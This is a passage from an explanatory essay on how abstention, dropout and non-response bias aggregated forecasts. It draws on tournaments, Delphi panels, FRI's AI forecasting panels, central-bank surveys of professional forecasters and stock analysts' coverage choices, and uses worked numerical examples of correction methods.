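The size of this trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose *n* people answer a question and *m* less-informed people are wondering whether to. Everyone's errors are independent, and nobody leans systematically high or low. Call the answerers' average squared error, measured from the true probability, *s*², and suppose that the waverers' is *k* times as large. The mean of the *n* forecasts then has an expected squared error of *s*² ÷ *n*. If everybody answers, it is

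(*n* + *m* × *k*) × *s*² ÷ (*n* + *m*)²

Abstention helps when the first figure is smaller, which works out as *k* > 2 + *m* ÷ *n*. For a panel of 40:

| Answer | Abstain | How many times larger the abstainers' squared error must be |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 |

A forecaster who is only slightly less accurate than the rest should therefore still answer. Abstention improves a simple mean only if the people who abstain are much less accurate than the others, and the more people abstain, the less accurate they have to be.

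The result changes when errors point the same way and so don't cancel, as when people with no idea write 50% for a rare accident. Abstention is therefore more valuable on questions where ignorance pushes everyone in one direction than on those where ignorant guesses scatter evenly around the truth. Organisers who can identify the weaker forecasts don't need abstention, because they can give those forecasts less weight.

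### Forecasters who go quiet

A tournament forecaster can also stop taking part without leaving a question blank. The Good Judgment Project let people update their forecasts whenever they liked. One of its questions was whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade any of eight major French banks in the last five months of 2012. Satopää and colleagues count 522 forecasters and 1,669 forecasts on it, or about three each, and note that forecasters generally updated very infrequently.

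No downgrade came, so a sensible forecaster would have lowered the probability of one as the deadline approached. Someone who entered 30% in August and never came back would still have had 30% on record in December. If the organisers average the Brier score over every day the question was open, that person scores 0.09, while someone who cut the same forecast to 5% halfway through scores about 0.046.

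Stale forecasts distort the aggregate too. If 400 of the 522 had stopped paying attention when their average forecast was 30%, and the other 122 had moved to 5%, the mean of all the forecasts on record would be 24%. The project's aggregation methods gave more weight to recent forecasts, which reduces this problem. But some people with old forecasts still check the news every week and see no reason to change their number. A button for reaffirming a forecast would distinguish them from people who have left.

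Mellers and colleagues found in the same tournament that how often people updated their forecasts was among the best predictors of their accuracy. People who stop updating, like those who answer few questions, therefore tend to be weaker forecasters, at least among volunteers forecasting events a few months away.

### Outliers in Delphi panels

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again over two or more rounds. The IDEA protocol is similar. Organisers often stop when the answers have converged, so they need to know whether that happened because people changed their minds or because people dropped out.

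Experts with unusual views have particular reasons to leave. The feedback shows them that they are outliers, and the classic form of the method asks outliers to justify their answers, which gives them more work in the next round than anyone else. In a 1999 review of the method, Gene Rowe and George Wright cite a 1984 report by Michael Bardecki that people with more extreme views were more likely to drop out. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because, as Rowe and Wright point out, Bardecki didn't fully describe the study.

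Dropout can produce a consensus by itself if experts with outlying answers leave at a higher rate. Suppose 40 experts each give a probability, and the organisers will declare consensus when 75% of the answers fall between 10% and 30%. In round one, 26 answers (65%) do. Two of those 26 experts then drop out, along with seven of the 14 outside the range. If nobody who remains changes their answer, 24 of the 31 answers (77%) are now in the range, and the organisers announce a consensus.

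They could catch the mistake by looking up the round-one answers of the 31 who stayed. Of those answers, 77% were also inside the range, so the discussion had moved nobody. They can also keep inviting people who missed a round. Annelies Boel and colleagues tested this in 2021 in a Delphi study about what trials of treatments for a form of spinal arthritis should measure. They randomly assigned participants to be invited either to every round or only to rounds that followed one they had answered. The response rate was 61% in the first group and 46% in the second, and the two groups chose nearly the same outcomes. So the dropout did little harm to that result, though choosing what to measure is a different task from forecasting.

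A forecasting panel that loses its outliers may be losing its best-informed members. Satopää and colleagues use a model in which forecasters differ because they have different information. Suppose that events of some type happen 30% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster who knows nothing more will say 30% every time, while one who knows a lot will say 5% in some cases and 80% in others. In this model, the forecasters whose forecasts vary most are the best informed. When Satopää and colleagues combined real forecasts on this basis, they got better results than methods that treat differences between people as random error. An outlier may instead be badly calibrated, and a panel's organisers usually can't tell before the event.

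### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on the chance that nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the extinction estimates it produced. FRI recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of IARPA's contest in some year. Entrants worked alone at first and then in teams, and FRI rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading others.

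By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had already shown that they would keep forecasting for a year, which they had to do to reach the top 2%. For most of the experts, the tournament was unfamiliar work on top of their own jobs. Participants who discussed it afterwards said that it was a drag at times and that their motivation had faded. By the time experts and superforecasters were debating each other, they had been participating for months and no longer had to post in the forums.

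At those rates, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained. Suppose that every expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, every superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and nobody changed their forecast. The average would still have fallen from 1.6% among all 169 participants to 1.3% among the 111 who stayed. A reader might wrongly conclude that the debate had lowered people's estimates by a fifth. FRI avoided this problem by reporting the groups separately.

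Reporting the groups separately doesn't deal with dropout inside a group. More than half of the original 80 experts dropped out, so worst-case bounds would allow the final median of all 80 to be any probability. But those bounds are too pessimistic here, because some dropouts had already made forecasts. An analyst can compare these with the first forecasts of those who stayed, and recompute the final median using each dropout's last forecast. The recomputation assumes that dropouts wouldn't have changed their minds, which is fairly safe in a tournament whose main puzzle was how little the two sides moved towards each other.

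Who signed up may have mattered more than who dropped out. FRI contacted organisations and laboratories, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose its experts from hundreds of people who expressed interest. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about human extinction is common. FRI warned that its experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. Specialists who thought the subject overblown had little reason to spend five months on it, and studying the dropouts can't show what people who never applied would have forecast.

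### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. It sends its members five or six questions about AI roughly every month, with three years of surveys planned. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as in many ways a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, but it has no teams or debates. Members forecast once per survey and must answer all or almost all of the questions, so people who complete the same survey have answered nearly the same questions and their scores are comparable.

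FRI drew up lists of prominent people in four fields, and then extended the lists when too few joined:

| Field | People on the extended lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel's published total is 339 experts, presumably because it includes people other invitees recommended. The 7% is about half of what AI Impacts got for a single survey in 2023, which is unsurprising because LEAP asks experts to commit for years.

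Some experts who joined dropped out, mostly early. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third. A good number of people probably tried the panel once and decided against it. The second wave was about AI in science, so some of the first drop might also reflect economists and policy staff avoiding an unfamiliar subject. If that were the main cause, many of them should have come back for the third wave, which was about the adoption of AI and its effects on society, but completions fell again.

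The exact size of the first fall is uncertain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts completed the second survey. If that was a 23% fall, about 360 experts completed the first survey, but only 339 completed any of the first three. FRI must therefore have counted completions differently in the two places.

Between the second and third waves, completions fell by 1.7% among economists, 4.7% among computer scientists, 5.3% among industry staff and 7.2% among policy staff. These are net figures, so a fall of 5% could mean that 10% left and 5% returned after a month off. Question selection also remains a problem, because members must answer every question in a survey but can still choose which surveys to take.

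FRI pays experts about $167 for each completed survey, or $2,000 for a full year, and offers prizes for accuracy and for well-written reasons. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. Superforecasters get half as much and typically spend 90 minutes, yet their completions fell by only 3.5% between the second and third waves, so habit and interest seem to keep people participating at least as well as money does. $167 is also unlikely to persuade a senior engineer at a leading AI company to take part.

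Those engineers are scarce on the panel. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people FRI first set out to invite but 8% of those who answered the first survey. The share of people with ties to effective altruism rose from 14% to 28%. FRI defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Taken at face value, the shares mean that people with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, and laboratory staff about 0.4 times as likely.

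To correct for this, FRI used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts respondents' weights until the panel matches the invitation list on one characteristic, then moves to the next, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match closely. FRI raked on experience, age, gender, continent, education, effective altruism ties and employment at a leading laboratory, and gave the four fields equal weight. After weighting, laboratory staff made up 16% of the panel and people with effective altruism ties 12%.

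Weighting hardly changed the forecasts. In each of the first three waves, its median effect on the experts' median forecasts was zero, and the largest single shift was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts on that question. This is more reassuring than if FRI had weighted only by age and gender, because ties to effective altruism are probably correlated with views about AI. But weighting assumes that the laboratory staff who answered think like those who didn't. If the busiest engineers, or those with the most to hide, expect faster progress than the few who answered, doubling the weight of those answers won't reveal it.

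Dropout matters most when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks whether experts have changed their minds. In spring 2026, FRI repeated a question from the first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies, using a ten-point scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people at both dates, including 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. Comparing everyone who answered in 2025 with everyone who answered in 2026 would have mixed changes of mind with changes in who answered. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

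Those rises can't come from a change in who answered, but they describe only the people who stayed. The 264 are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of the first three surveys. If a third of the original experts had left and lowered their estimates by 0.4 while the rest raised theirs by 0.2, the average across all the original experts wouldn't have changed. Nothing suggests that the leavers did this, and most AI news in those months gave reason to raise estimates. FRI could check part of this by comparing the first-wave answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed, and more of it by paying a random sample of the leavers to answer that one question again.

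## Changing panels of economic forecasters

Central banks have run forecasting panels for much longer than FRI. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in late 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. About 40 economists answer each quarter. The European Central Bank (ECB) started a similar survey for the euro area in January 1999, and a little under 60 forecasters answer it on average. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) explain in *Surveys of Professionals* that participants in both surveys give single figures for variables such as inflation and growth. For some variables they also give a histogram, assigning a probability to each of several ranges, such as 2% to 3% inflation.

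The organisers publish each person's answers under an anonymous number, so anyone can see which rounds a forecaster skipped and what they said before and after.

Forecasters skip many rounds. Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, counts almost 450 contributors to the US survey over 210 quarters, with an average of 19 forecasts each. The 49 people who took part in 2020 missed, on average, about a quarter of that year's four rounds.

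### An average that moves by itself

A composition effect is a change in an aggregate that comes from a change in who answered, with no one changing their mind. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, illustrate it with four invented forecasters of next year's inflation. Each has a central forecast, which is the median of their own distribution, and a degree of uncertainty, which is the gap between its 25th and 75th percentiles:

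| Forecaster | Central forecast | Uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2 |
| B | 4% | 1 |
| C | 2% | 2 |
| D | 2% | 1 |
| Average of all four | 3% | 1.5 |
| Average if D doesn't answer | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| Average if A doesn't answer | 2.7% | 1.3 |

Suppose all four economists answer in the first quarter and their views don't change in the second. If D misses the second survey, the group seems to expect more inflation and to be less sure about it. If A misses it instead, the group seems to expect less inflation and to be more confident.

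In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed reported that, according to 50 forecasters, the US economy would grow at an annual rate of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg and colleagues found that only 42 of the previous survey's 48 participants had returned and that eight others had joined. The Fed didn't mention these changes in its press release. At the extreme, they say, six optimists might have been replaced by eight pessimists.

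That probably explains only a small part of the fall. Suppose the published figures were medians, the 42 all repeated their old forecasts, the six who left had been the most optimistic panelists, and the eight newcomers were the most pessimistic. The median would then move from between the 24th and 25th lowest of the 42 repeated forecasts to between the 17th and 18th. The two medians would have to be 1.5 points apart to account for the whole fall, although both are near the middle of the 42 forecasts. A reader of the press release couldn't have done even this rough check, because it gave only the number 50.

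The Fed has sometimes told readers that changes in the panel affected its forecasts. In early 2007 it noted that new members expected lower inflation than earlier participants did, which had contributed to a fall in the panel's long-term inflation forecast. In 2004 its staff considered separately tracking people who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that nobody had.

### How much the US panel changes

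Engelberg and colleagues counted who answered the inflation questions in the US survey from 1992 to 2006. They found that 140 people took part at least once, with about 34 in a typical survey. Four quarters later, about nine of those 34 did not answer, and about ten others did. Two surveys a year apart therefore involve 43 or 44 people, of whom only about 25 answered both times.

Panel members who answered one survey had an 83% chance of answering the next, compared with 50% for those who had missed one. Neither Engelberg and colleagues nor the Fed knew why people didn't respond, though the Fed's staff guessed that workload and holidays were among the reasons. The Fed recruited in bursts when the panel got small, so many new members joined at once.

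Changes in a panel's membership would only add noise if the forecasters who joined or left resembled the rest and skipped rounds for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. Engelberg and colleagues found no evidence to justify either assumption, and they found lasting differences between forecasters. A forecaster's uncertainty about inflation in one survey had a correlation of 0.59 with their uncertainty a year later and 0.55 with their uncertainty four years later. Central forecasts were less stable, with correlations of 0.48 after one year and 0.11 after four.

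Two panel members show how large these differences can be. From 2000 to 2006, forecaster 472 never spread the probabilities over more than three ranges and often used only one or two. Forecaster 483 never used fewer than three and often used all ten. Each missed at least a quarter of the forecasts the Fed requested. When 483 skipped a round that 472 answered, the panel looked more certain about inflation, regardless of what was happening to prices.

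The ECB's panel can change even faster. López-Pérez (2015), in *Weighted Averages of Individual Measures of Uncertainty*, reports that 49 forecasters submitted a histogram for growth two years ahead in the second quarter of 2005, but only 35 did in the third. When he recalculated the survey's uncertainty using only people who had answered two rounds in a row, he found that the change in membership could have a large effect and sometimes reversed the apparent direction of the change in uncertainty.

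### Uncertain forecasters stay away

López-Pérez (2016), in *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey*, found that forecasters were less likely to reply to the ECB when uncertainty about the economy was higher, and that the effect was both statistically and economically significant. Forecasters who were less certain individually also seemed less likely to reply. He concludes that forecasts may not be missing at random and that measures of uncertainty based on the survey could be too low. One likely reason for not replying is that forecasting takes more effort in a crisis.

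An invented panel shows what this does to the figures. Half its members are cautious and half are confident, and in a normal quarter 80% of each group reply. In a crisis everyone becomes less certain by half a point, and the cautious members reply less often than the confident ones:

| | Cautious members' uncertainty | Confident members' uncertainty | Who replies | True average | Published average |
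|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal quarter | 2.0 | 1.0 | 80% of each group | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Crisis | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% of cautious, 75% of confident | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The published figure rises by 0.4 points instead of 0.5, which understates the increase by a fifth. The error would be larger if the members whose uncertainty rose most were also the most likely not to respond.

The trade magazine Central Banking reported an earlier version of López-Pérez's work under the headline *Overconfident forecasters may be 'overrepresented' in ECB survey*. Forecasters who report little uncertainty may simply know more, but López-Pérez (2015) cites a study of the ECB survey by Geoff Kenny, Thomas Kostka and Federico Masera in which the forecasters who performed best gave more probability to extreme outcomes. When López-Pérez gave more weight to forecasters with good records, uncertainty rose much more after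 the start of the financial crisis than it did in the simple average. If the cautious forecasters are often the good ones, the survey loses some of its best answers when they don't respond.

### Joiners and leavers

People who join or leave a panel might also forecast differently from regular members. *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (Clements, 2021) tested this on 96 rounds of the US survey, from 1991 to 2014. In the basic test, a joiner was someone answering for the first time, and a leaver was someone who didn't answer any of the next eight surveys. A typical round had about 39 people but, on average, only 1.4 joiners and 1.4 leavers, so Clements also used a statistical method designed for such small groups.

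Clements scored single-number forecasts by their squared error. For histograms he used the ranked probability score, which adds up the probability range by range before comparing it with the outcome. Suppose inflation turns out to be between 3% and 4%, and a forecaster had given 20% to the range 1–2%, 50% to 2–3% and 30% to 3–4%. The running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1, when a perfect forecast would have had 0, 0 and 1:

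(0.2 − 0)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.53

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who swapped the first two probabilities would score 0.74, because they put more probability far from the actual outcome. The ordinary squared-gap score, calculated separately for each range, would give both forecasters 0.78.

Clements then compared joiners and leavers with the other people who answered the same survey, so that a wave of joiners wouldn't look skilled just for arriving in a calm year. He found that:

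- Joiners' and leavers' histograms for inflation were both less accurate than those of regular members. The evidence was stronger when he allowed joiners several rounds to learn.
- Their histograms for growth were about as accurate as everyone else's.
- Leavers' single-number forecasts of growth were less accurate.

These comparisons treat all the members of a group as alike. Clements repeated them after adjusting for each person's usual accuracy, which in effect compares people with themselves at other times. Most of the results were broadly the same, but leavers' inflation histograms were no longer clearly worse. Some leavers had probably been weaker forecasters throughout their time on the panel, rather than getting worse before they left. Joiners' weakness is easier to attribute to inexperience, since few economists regularly write histograms in their ordinary work.

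A panel doesn't reliably lose its worst forecasters. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) studied US panel members who had made at least ten forecasts. Those who had made more forecasts were often less likely to leave. Past errors helped predict departure for only a few of the variables, and in many of those cases people with larger errors were less likely to leave. An organiser therefore can't assume that departures improve the average forecast.

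### Comparing the same people

The simplest remedy, which FRI used, is to compare only the people who answered both surveys. Engelberg and colleagues did this for pairs of first-quarter surveys a year apart. For central forecasts of inflation, the results were almost identical to those from the usual method, which compares everyone who answered each survey. For uncertainty, the two methods sometimes gave opposite results. The usual method showed uncertainty rising from 1998 to 1999 and from 2001 to 2002, but it fell among people who answered both surveys. This fits their finding that a person's degree of uncertainty lasts for years, so replacing an uncertain forecaster with a confident one changes the figures.

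To include people who missed one of the two surveys, Engelberg and colleagues put limits on each missing answer, as worst-case bounds do. But they used narrower limits, by assuming that no absent forecaster changed their mind by more than the largest rise or the largest fall among the people who answered twice. Here is an invented example with five forecasters of inflation:

| Forecaster | First survey | Second survey | Change |
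|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.4% | +0.4 |
| B | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| C | 3.0% | 2.8% | −0.2 |
| D | 3.5% | no answer | assumed between −0.2 and +0.4 |
| E | no answer | 1.5% | assumed between −0.2 and +0.4 |
| Average of those who answered | 2.75% | 2.3% | −0.45 |

The published average falls by 0.45 points. Among A, B and C it rises by about 0.07. For all five, the average change is lowest if D and E both fell by 0.2, and highest if they both rose by 0.4:

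(0.4 + 0 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2) ÷ 5 = −0.04

(0.4 + 0 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = +0.20

Even the lowest possible change is well above −0.45, so the apparent fall is a composition effect. In the real survey, Engelberg and colleagues applied the same idea to the panel's median instead of its average. The usual figures always fell within the resulting bounds, so the data couldn't show that those figures were wrong for the whole group.

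Clements points out that the assumption treats a first-time respondent the same as a regular member who missed one round. The limits might also be too narrow if nonrespondents differ systematically from respondents. López-Pérez's results make this a concern in a crisis, when the forecasters whose uncertainty has risen most may be the ones who don't reply.

Engelberg and colleagues suggest that readers follow individual forecasters instead, using a chart with one arrow per person that runs from the person's old forecast and uncertainty to the new ones. For the surveys before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, such a chart shows that nearly everyone cut their growth forecast, but some became more certain and others less, a difference that a published average would have hidden.

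### Correcting the average

A central bank that wants the best forecast of inflation may care less about whose minds changed than about how much weight each forecaster deserves. It could try to learn those weights from past results, but the usual statistical method needs a set of rounds that the same people all answered. Capistrán and Timmermann simulated a panel with gaps like those in the US survey. In about a third of the simulated periods, too few people had a long enough shared record, so the method fell back on the simple average.

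They propose correcting the average itself, using its own history:

corrected forecast = *a* + *b* × average forecast

An ordinary regression of past outcomes on past average forecasts gives the intercept *a* and the slope *b*. If forecasters have tended to expect too much inflation, *a* can be negative. If their average tends to swing too widely, *b* will be less than 1. The regression estimates only these two numbers, however many forecasters join or leave the panel, and the averages include every forecast.

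Random error in individual forecasts is one reason *b* might be below 1. Suppose that each forecast is the true signal plus an independent error, and that the errors have the same variance as the signal. The best *b* is then *N* ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of forecasters. This is 0.8 for four forecasters and about 0.98 for forty, so the correction needs to change as a panel shrinks.

Capistrán and Timmermann also tried filling the gaps. They modelled each person's forecasts as a slowly drifting level plus noise, and used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It estimates the missing values, uses them to re-estimate how fast the level drifts and how noisy the answers are, and repeats until the estimates settle. Someone who said 2.0%, missed two rounds and came back with 2.6% might be assigned 2.2% and 2.4% for the missed rounds. The method can only fill gaps for people who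 return. It completes the old records so that the bank can estimate weights from them.

In simulations, the corrected average did best overall, and filling the gaps brought modest improvements. On actual data for 14 variables from the US survey, the simple average was very hard to beat, and filling the gaps did worse. A version that used the correction only when it had improved past forecasts by enough to justify its two extra parameters beat the simple average for close to half of the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment.

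But the correction doesn't remove composition effects. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.8, the four invented forecasters' average of 3% is corrected to 2.7%. When D doesn't take part, the average rises to 3.3% and the corrected forecast to almost 3%, although nobody has changed their forecast. Engelberg and colleagues also note that the method lacks an assumption about how people join and leave that would justify applying a correction learned from past panels to future ones.

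### Filling the gaps

Bürgi looked for the best way to guess a missing forecast from what the same person said before. In his model, a new forecast is a weighted average of the person's previous forecast for the same event and whatever news has arrived since. Nobody can observe how an absent forecaster read the news, but the change in everyone else's average gives a good idea of it. Under these assumptions, the absent person should stay on the same side of the average as before, at a smaller distance:

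gap from the average now = *b* × gap from the average last time

Suppose a forecaster expected 3.0% inflation for next year when the average forecast was 2.4%, and then missed a survey in which the average rose to 3.0%. If *b* is 0.7, the best guess for the missing forecast is 3.0 + 0.7 × 0.6, or about 3.4%. Carrying the old answer forward would leave the forecaster at 3.0%, which assumes they did not respond to the news that raised the average.

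To test the rule, Bürgi randomly deleted 10% of the answers from Bloomberg and *Wall Street Journal* surveys of professional forecasters and compared several methods of estimating them. Carrying old answers forward did badly. For growth forecasts in the Bloomberg survey, his rule's estimates came closest to the deleted answers. Most of its advantage disappeared when every method had to fill all the gaps, using the simple average wherever it produced no estimate. He concludes that no method is best for every purpose, although his usually does quite well.

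A weakness of the test is that it deletes answers at random, while Bürgi says in his introduction that missing forecasts aren't fully random. A rule that recovers randomly deleted answers may do worse with people who didn't respond because the news had unsettled them.

### Keeping absent forecasters in the model

Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, account for absences when combining forecasts. In their model, every forecaster has a forecast in every round, even if they don't report it. The model estimates the missing forecasts from the reported ones and from how closely the forecasters' views are assumed to move together.

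A simplified example shows how this works. The model gives two forecasters, A and B, a weight of one half each, and before the survey it expects A to say 2% and B to say 3%. If both do so, the combined forecast is 2.5%. If B doesn't answer and the bank averages whatever it has, the forecast drops to 2%. In the model, B's missing forecast is instead

3% + *r* × (A's forecast − 2%)

where *r* is the correlation between the two, assuming that their forecasts vary equally. If A says 2%, B's estimate stays at 3% and the combined forecast stays at 2.5%. If A says 3% and *r* is 0.9, B's estimate becomes 3.9% and the combined forecast 3.45%. Most of B's influence passes to A, because A is a good guide to what B would have said. If *r* were zero, B's estimate would remain 3% whatever A said.

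The absence also makes the combined forecast less certain. With *r* at 0.9, A's answer leaves 19% of the variance in B's forecast unexplained (1 − 0.9²), so the model widens its range of likely outcomes. When a forecaster joins or returns, the model sets a starting weight for them and adjusts the other weights so that the arrival alone doesn't move the combined forecast.

Johnson and colleagues tested the model on the ECB's inflation forecasts. They used the first 42 quarters to set it up and the next 57 to compare it with simpler methods. One measure was the typical size of the error in the single-number forecast. The other was a running total of how much probability each method gave to what actually happened, compared with the simple average:

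| Method | Typical error (simple average = 1) | Score for probabilities (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of those who answered | 1.00 | 0 |
| Old forecasts carried forward | 1.03 | −8.5 |
| Gaps filled with each person's own average | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Absent forecasters kept in the model | 0.92 | 33.1 |

An 8% smaller error is a useful gain, since the simple average is known to be hard to beat. The score of 33 is more impressive because it means that, in a typical quarter, the model gave the actual inflation rate about 1.8 times as much probability as the simple average did. Most of this advantage came during one unusual episode, the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed, and the model fell behind for a while in the middle of the period.

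The gain in accuracy also depends on the correlation that the researchers set between forecasters' views. The 0.92 comes from a correlation of 0.99. With a correlation of zero, the typical error was about 16% larger than the simple average's, although the probabilities still scored well. For unemployment, a correlation of zero worked better, cutting the error by 38%, compared with only 5% at 0.99. A central bank using the method for the first time wouldn't know which correlation to pick.

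Johnson and colleagues used only the 16 forecasters who had answered most often, out of more than 130 who have taken part. With 20 forecasters, the gain in accuracy on inflation fell from about 8% to between 2% and 4%. The test therefore gives little evidence about the many panel members who answer a few times and drop out.

Johnson and colleagues also observe that people who answered more often tended to make smaller errors, which suggests that participation isn't random. They chose not to model why people miss rounds, because they wanted a method that a central bank could use without knowing the reasons. The model therefore treats a forecaster who is on holiday in the same way as one who can't make sense of the outlook. In both cases it widens the combined forecast to reflect the lost information, but it doesn't allow for the chance that the second forecaster stayed away because they were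 unusually worried.

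## Financial analysts who stay silent about bad prospects

The reason for a forecaster's silence is often easier to guess in the stock market than in a central bank's survey, because companies and the analysts who cover them mostly gain by spreading good news and lose by spreading bad. Researchers can also check the guess against the profits that companies later report.

### Why silence can count as bad news

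Economists have argued that, under the right conditions, staying silent hides nothing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. A buyer who notices that a fact is missing will assume it is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to report everything. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a little earlier.

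Suppose four companies know that their shares are worth £100, £80, £60 and £40. Investors know the four values but not which company has which, and any company can prove its value or stay silent.

- If all four stay silent, each share sells for the average, £70.
- The £100 company does better by proving its value. The three that are still silent are then worth £60 on average.
- The £80 company now loses £20 by staying silent, so it speaks too, and the average for the other two falls to £50.
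- The £60 company speaks, and investors can work out that the last one is worth £40.

The £40 company never has to announce anything, because its silence gives investors the same information.

### What stops the process

The argument depends on investors knowing that each company has something to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explains why managers might withhold information such as their own earnings forecasts, even when publishing it wouldn't help competitors. Investors can't be sure that a silent manager has a forecast, so they can't tell whether the manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

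Suppose there are many companies, a quarter of them at each of the four values, but only half the managers know what their own company is worth. If the informed managers at £60 and £40 stay silent, then out of every 100 companies the silent ones are 50 with uninformed managers, worth £70 on average, and 25 with informed managers, worth £50 on average. Investors will pay

(50 × £70 + 25 × £50) ÷ 75 = £63

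The £60 company gets more by staying silent than by speaking, so the process stops there. How bad silence looks depends on how many managers investors believe to be informed:

| Managers who know their company's value | Informed managers who stay silent | Price of a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only those at £40 | £40 |
| 90% | Only those at £40 | £49 |
| 50% | Those at £60 and £40 | £63 |
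| 10% | Those at £60 and £40 | £69 |

When hardly anyone is informed, silence costs a company almost nothing.

The process also stops when speaking takes too much money or effort. If a company must spend £15 to prove its value, the £60 company would have £45 after speaking but £50 if it stayed silent alongside the £40 company. For an expert answering a survey, the obstacle might be an afternoon's work.

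### Choosing which companies to cover

Brokerage firms employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings and to rate their shares, usually on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Analysts can't follow every company, and they have some freedom to choose which ones they cover. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, tested whether analysts choose the companies they think well of. Their data covered 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who reported on 3,774 companies between July 1987 and December 1994. McNichols and O'Brien treated a company as newly added if it first appeared in an analyst's reports more than six months after the analyst entered the database. The database recorded when analysts dropped a company.

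Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, reused this data and published the ratings:

| Rating | Strong buy | Buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of a newly added company | 44% | 25% | 29% | 2% |
| Later rating of a company already covered | 24% | 25% | 41% | 10% |
| Last rating before the analyst dropped the company | 23% | 17% | 50% | 11% |
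| Rating of a company the analyst went on covering | 31% | 26% | 35% | 8% |

Analysts gave "strong buy" to newly added companies almost twice as often as to those they already covered. The last ratings analysts gave to companies they dropped were lower than their ratings of companies they kept, but nearly nine in ten dropped companies were still rated "hold" or better. If analysts had turned against the companies they dropped, most had not said so in a rating.

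Later profits suggest that the analysts' choices reflected real information. In the first financial year to end after the rating or the drop, the typical newly added company had a return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' stake) 6.0 percentage points above its industry's median, versus 4.4 for companies already covered. The typical dropped company was 3.2 points above its industry, versus 5.1 for those the analysts kept. Returns were lower still among companies that none of the sampled analysts covered, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997).

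McNichols suggested several motives for staying silent, including an analyst's reputation for picking winners. A "buy" report can interest any investor, but a "sell" report mostly interests people who already own the shares, so good news brings the brokerage more commissions. The companies an analyst covers are also potential clients for the brokerage's investment bankers and a source of information for the analyst. McNichols guessed that some analysts warn fund managers about bad prospects by phone and publish nothing.

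### An optimistic average from honest analysts

Under this explanation, analysts report "truthfully but selectively", as Francis, Chen and colleagues (2004) put it in *Security Analyst Independence*. Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $1.00, $1.50, $2.00, $2.50 and $3.00 per share, an average of $2.00. If the two gloomiest publish nothing, the published average is $2.50. If the company then earns $2.00, the published average was 25% too high, even though everyone who published believed their own forecast. The bias is upward because analysts with higher forecasts are more willing to publish. The published forecasts also span only $1, while the analysts' real views span $2, so the analysts seem to agree more than they do.

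Hayes and Levine (2000) tried to correct for this silence in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*. They assumed that analysts' real views follow a bell curve whose low end is missing from the published forecasts, and estimated the centre of the whole curve. For example, if the real views centre on $2.00 with a standard deviation of $0.50, and everyone below $1.75 stays silent, 31% of the forecasts are missing and the published mean is about $2.25. Their adjusted earnings estimates were more accurate and less biased than the ordinary mean or median, which is good evidence that low forecasts were missing. In any single case, though, the method could give a misleading estimate if analysts' opinions are naturally lopsided and no low forecasts are missing.

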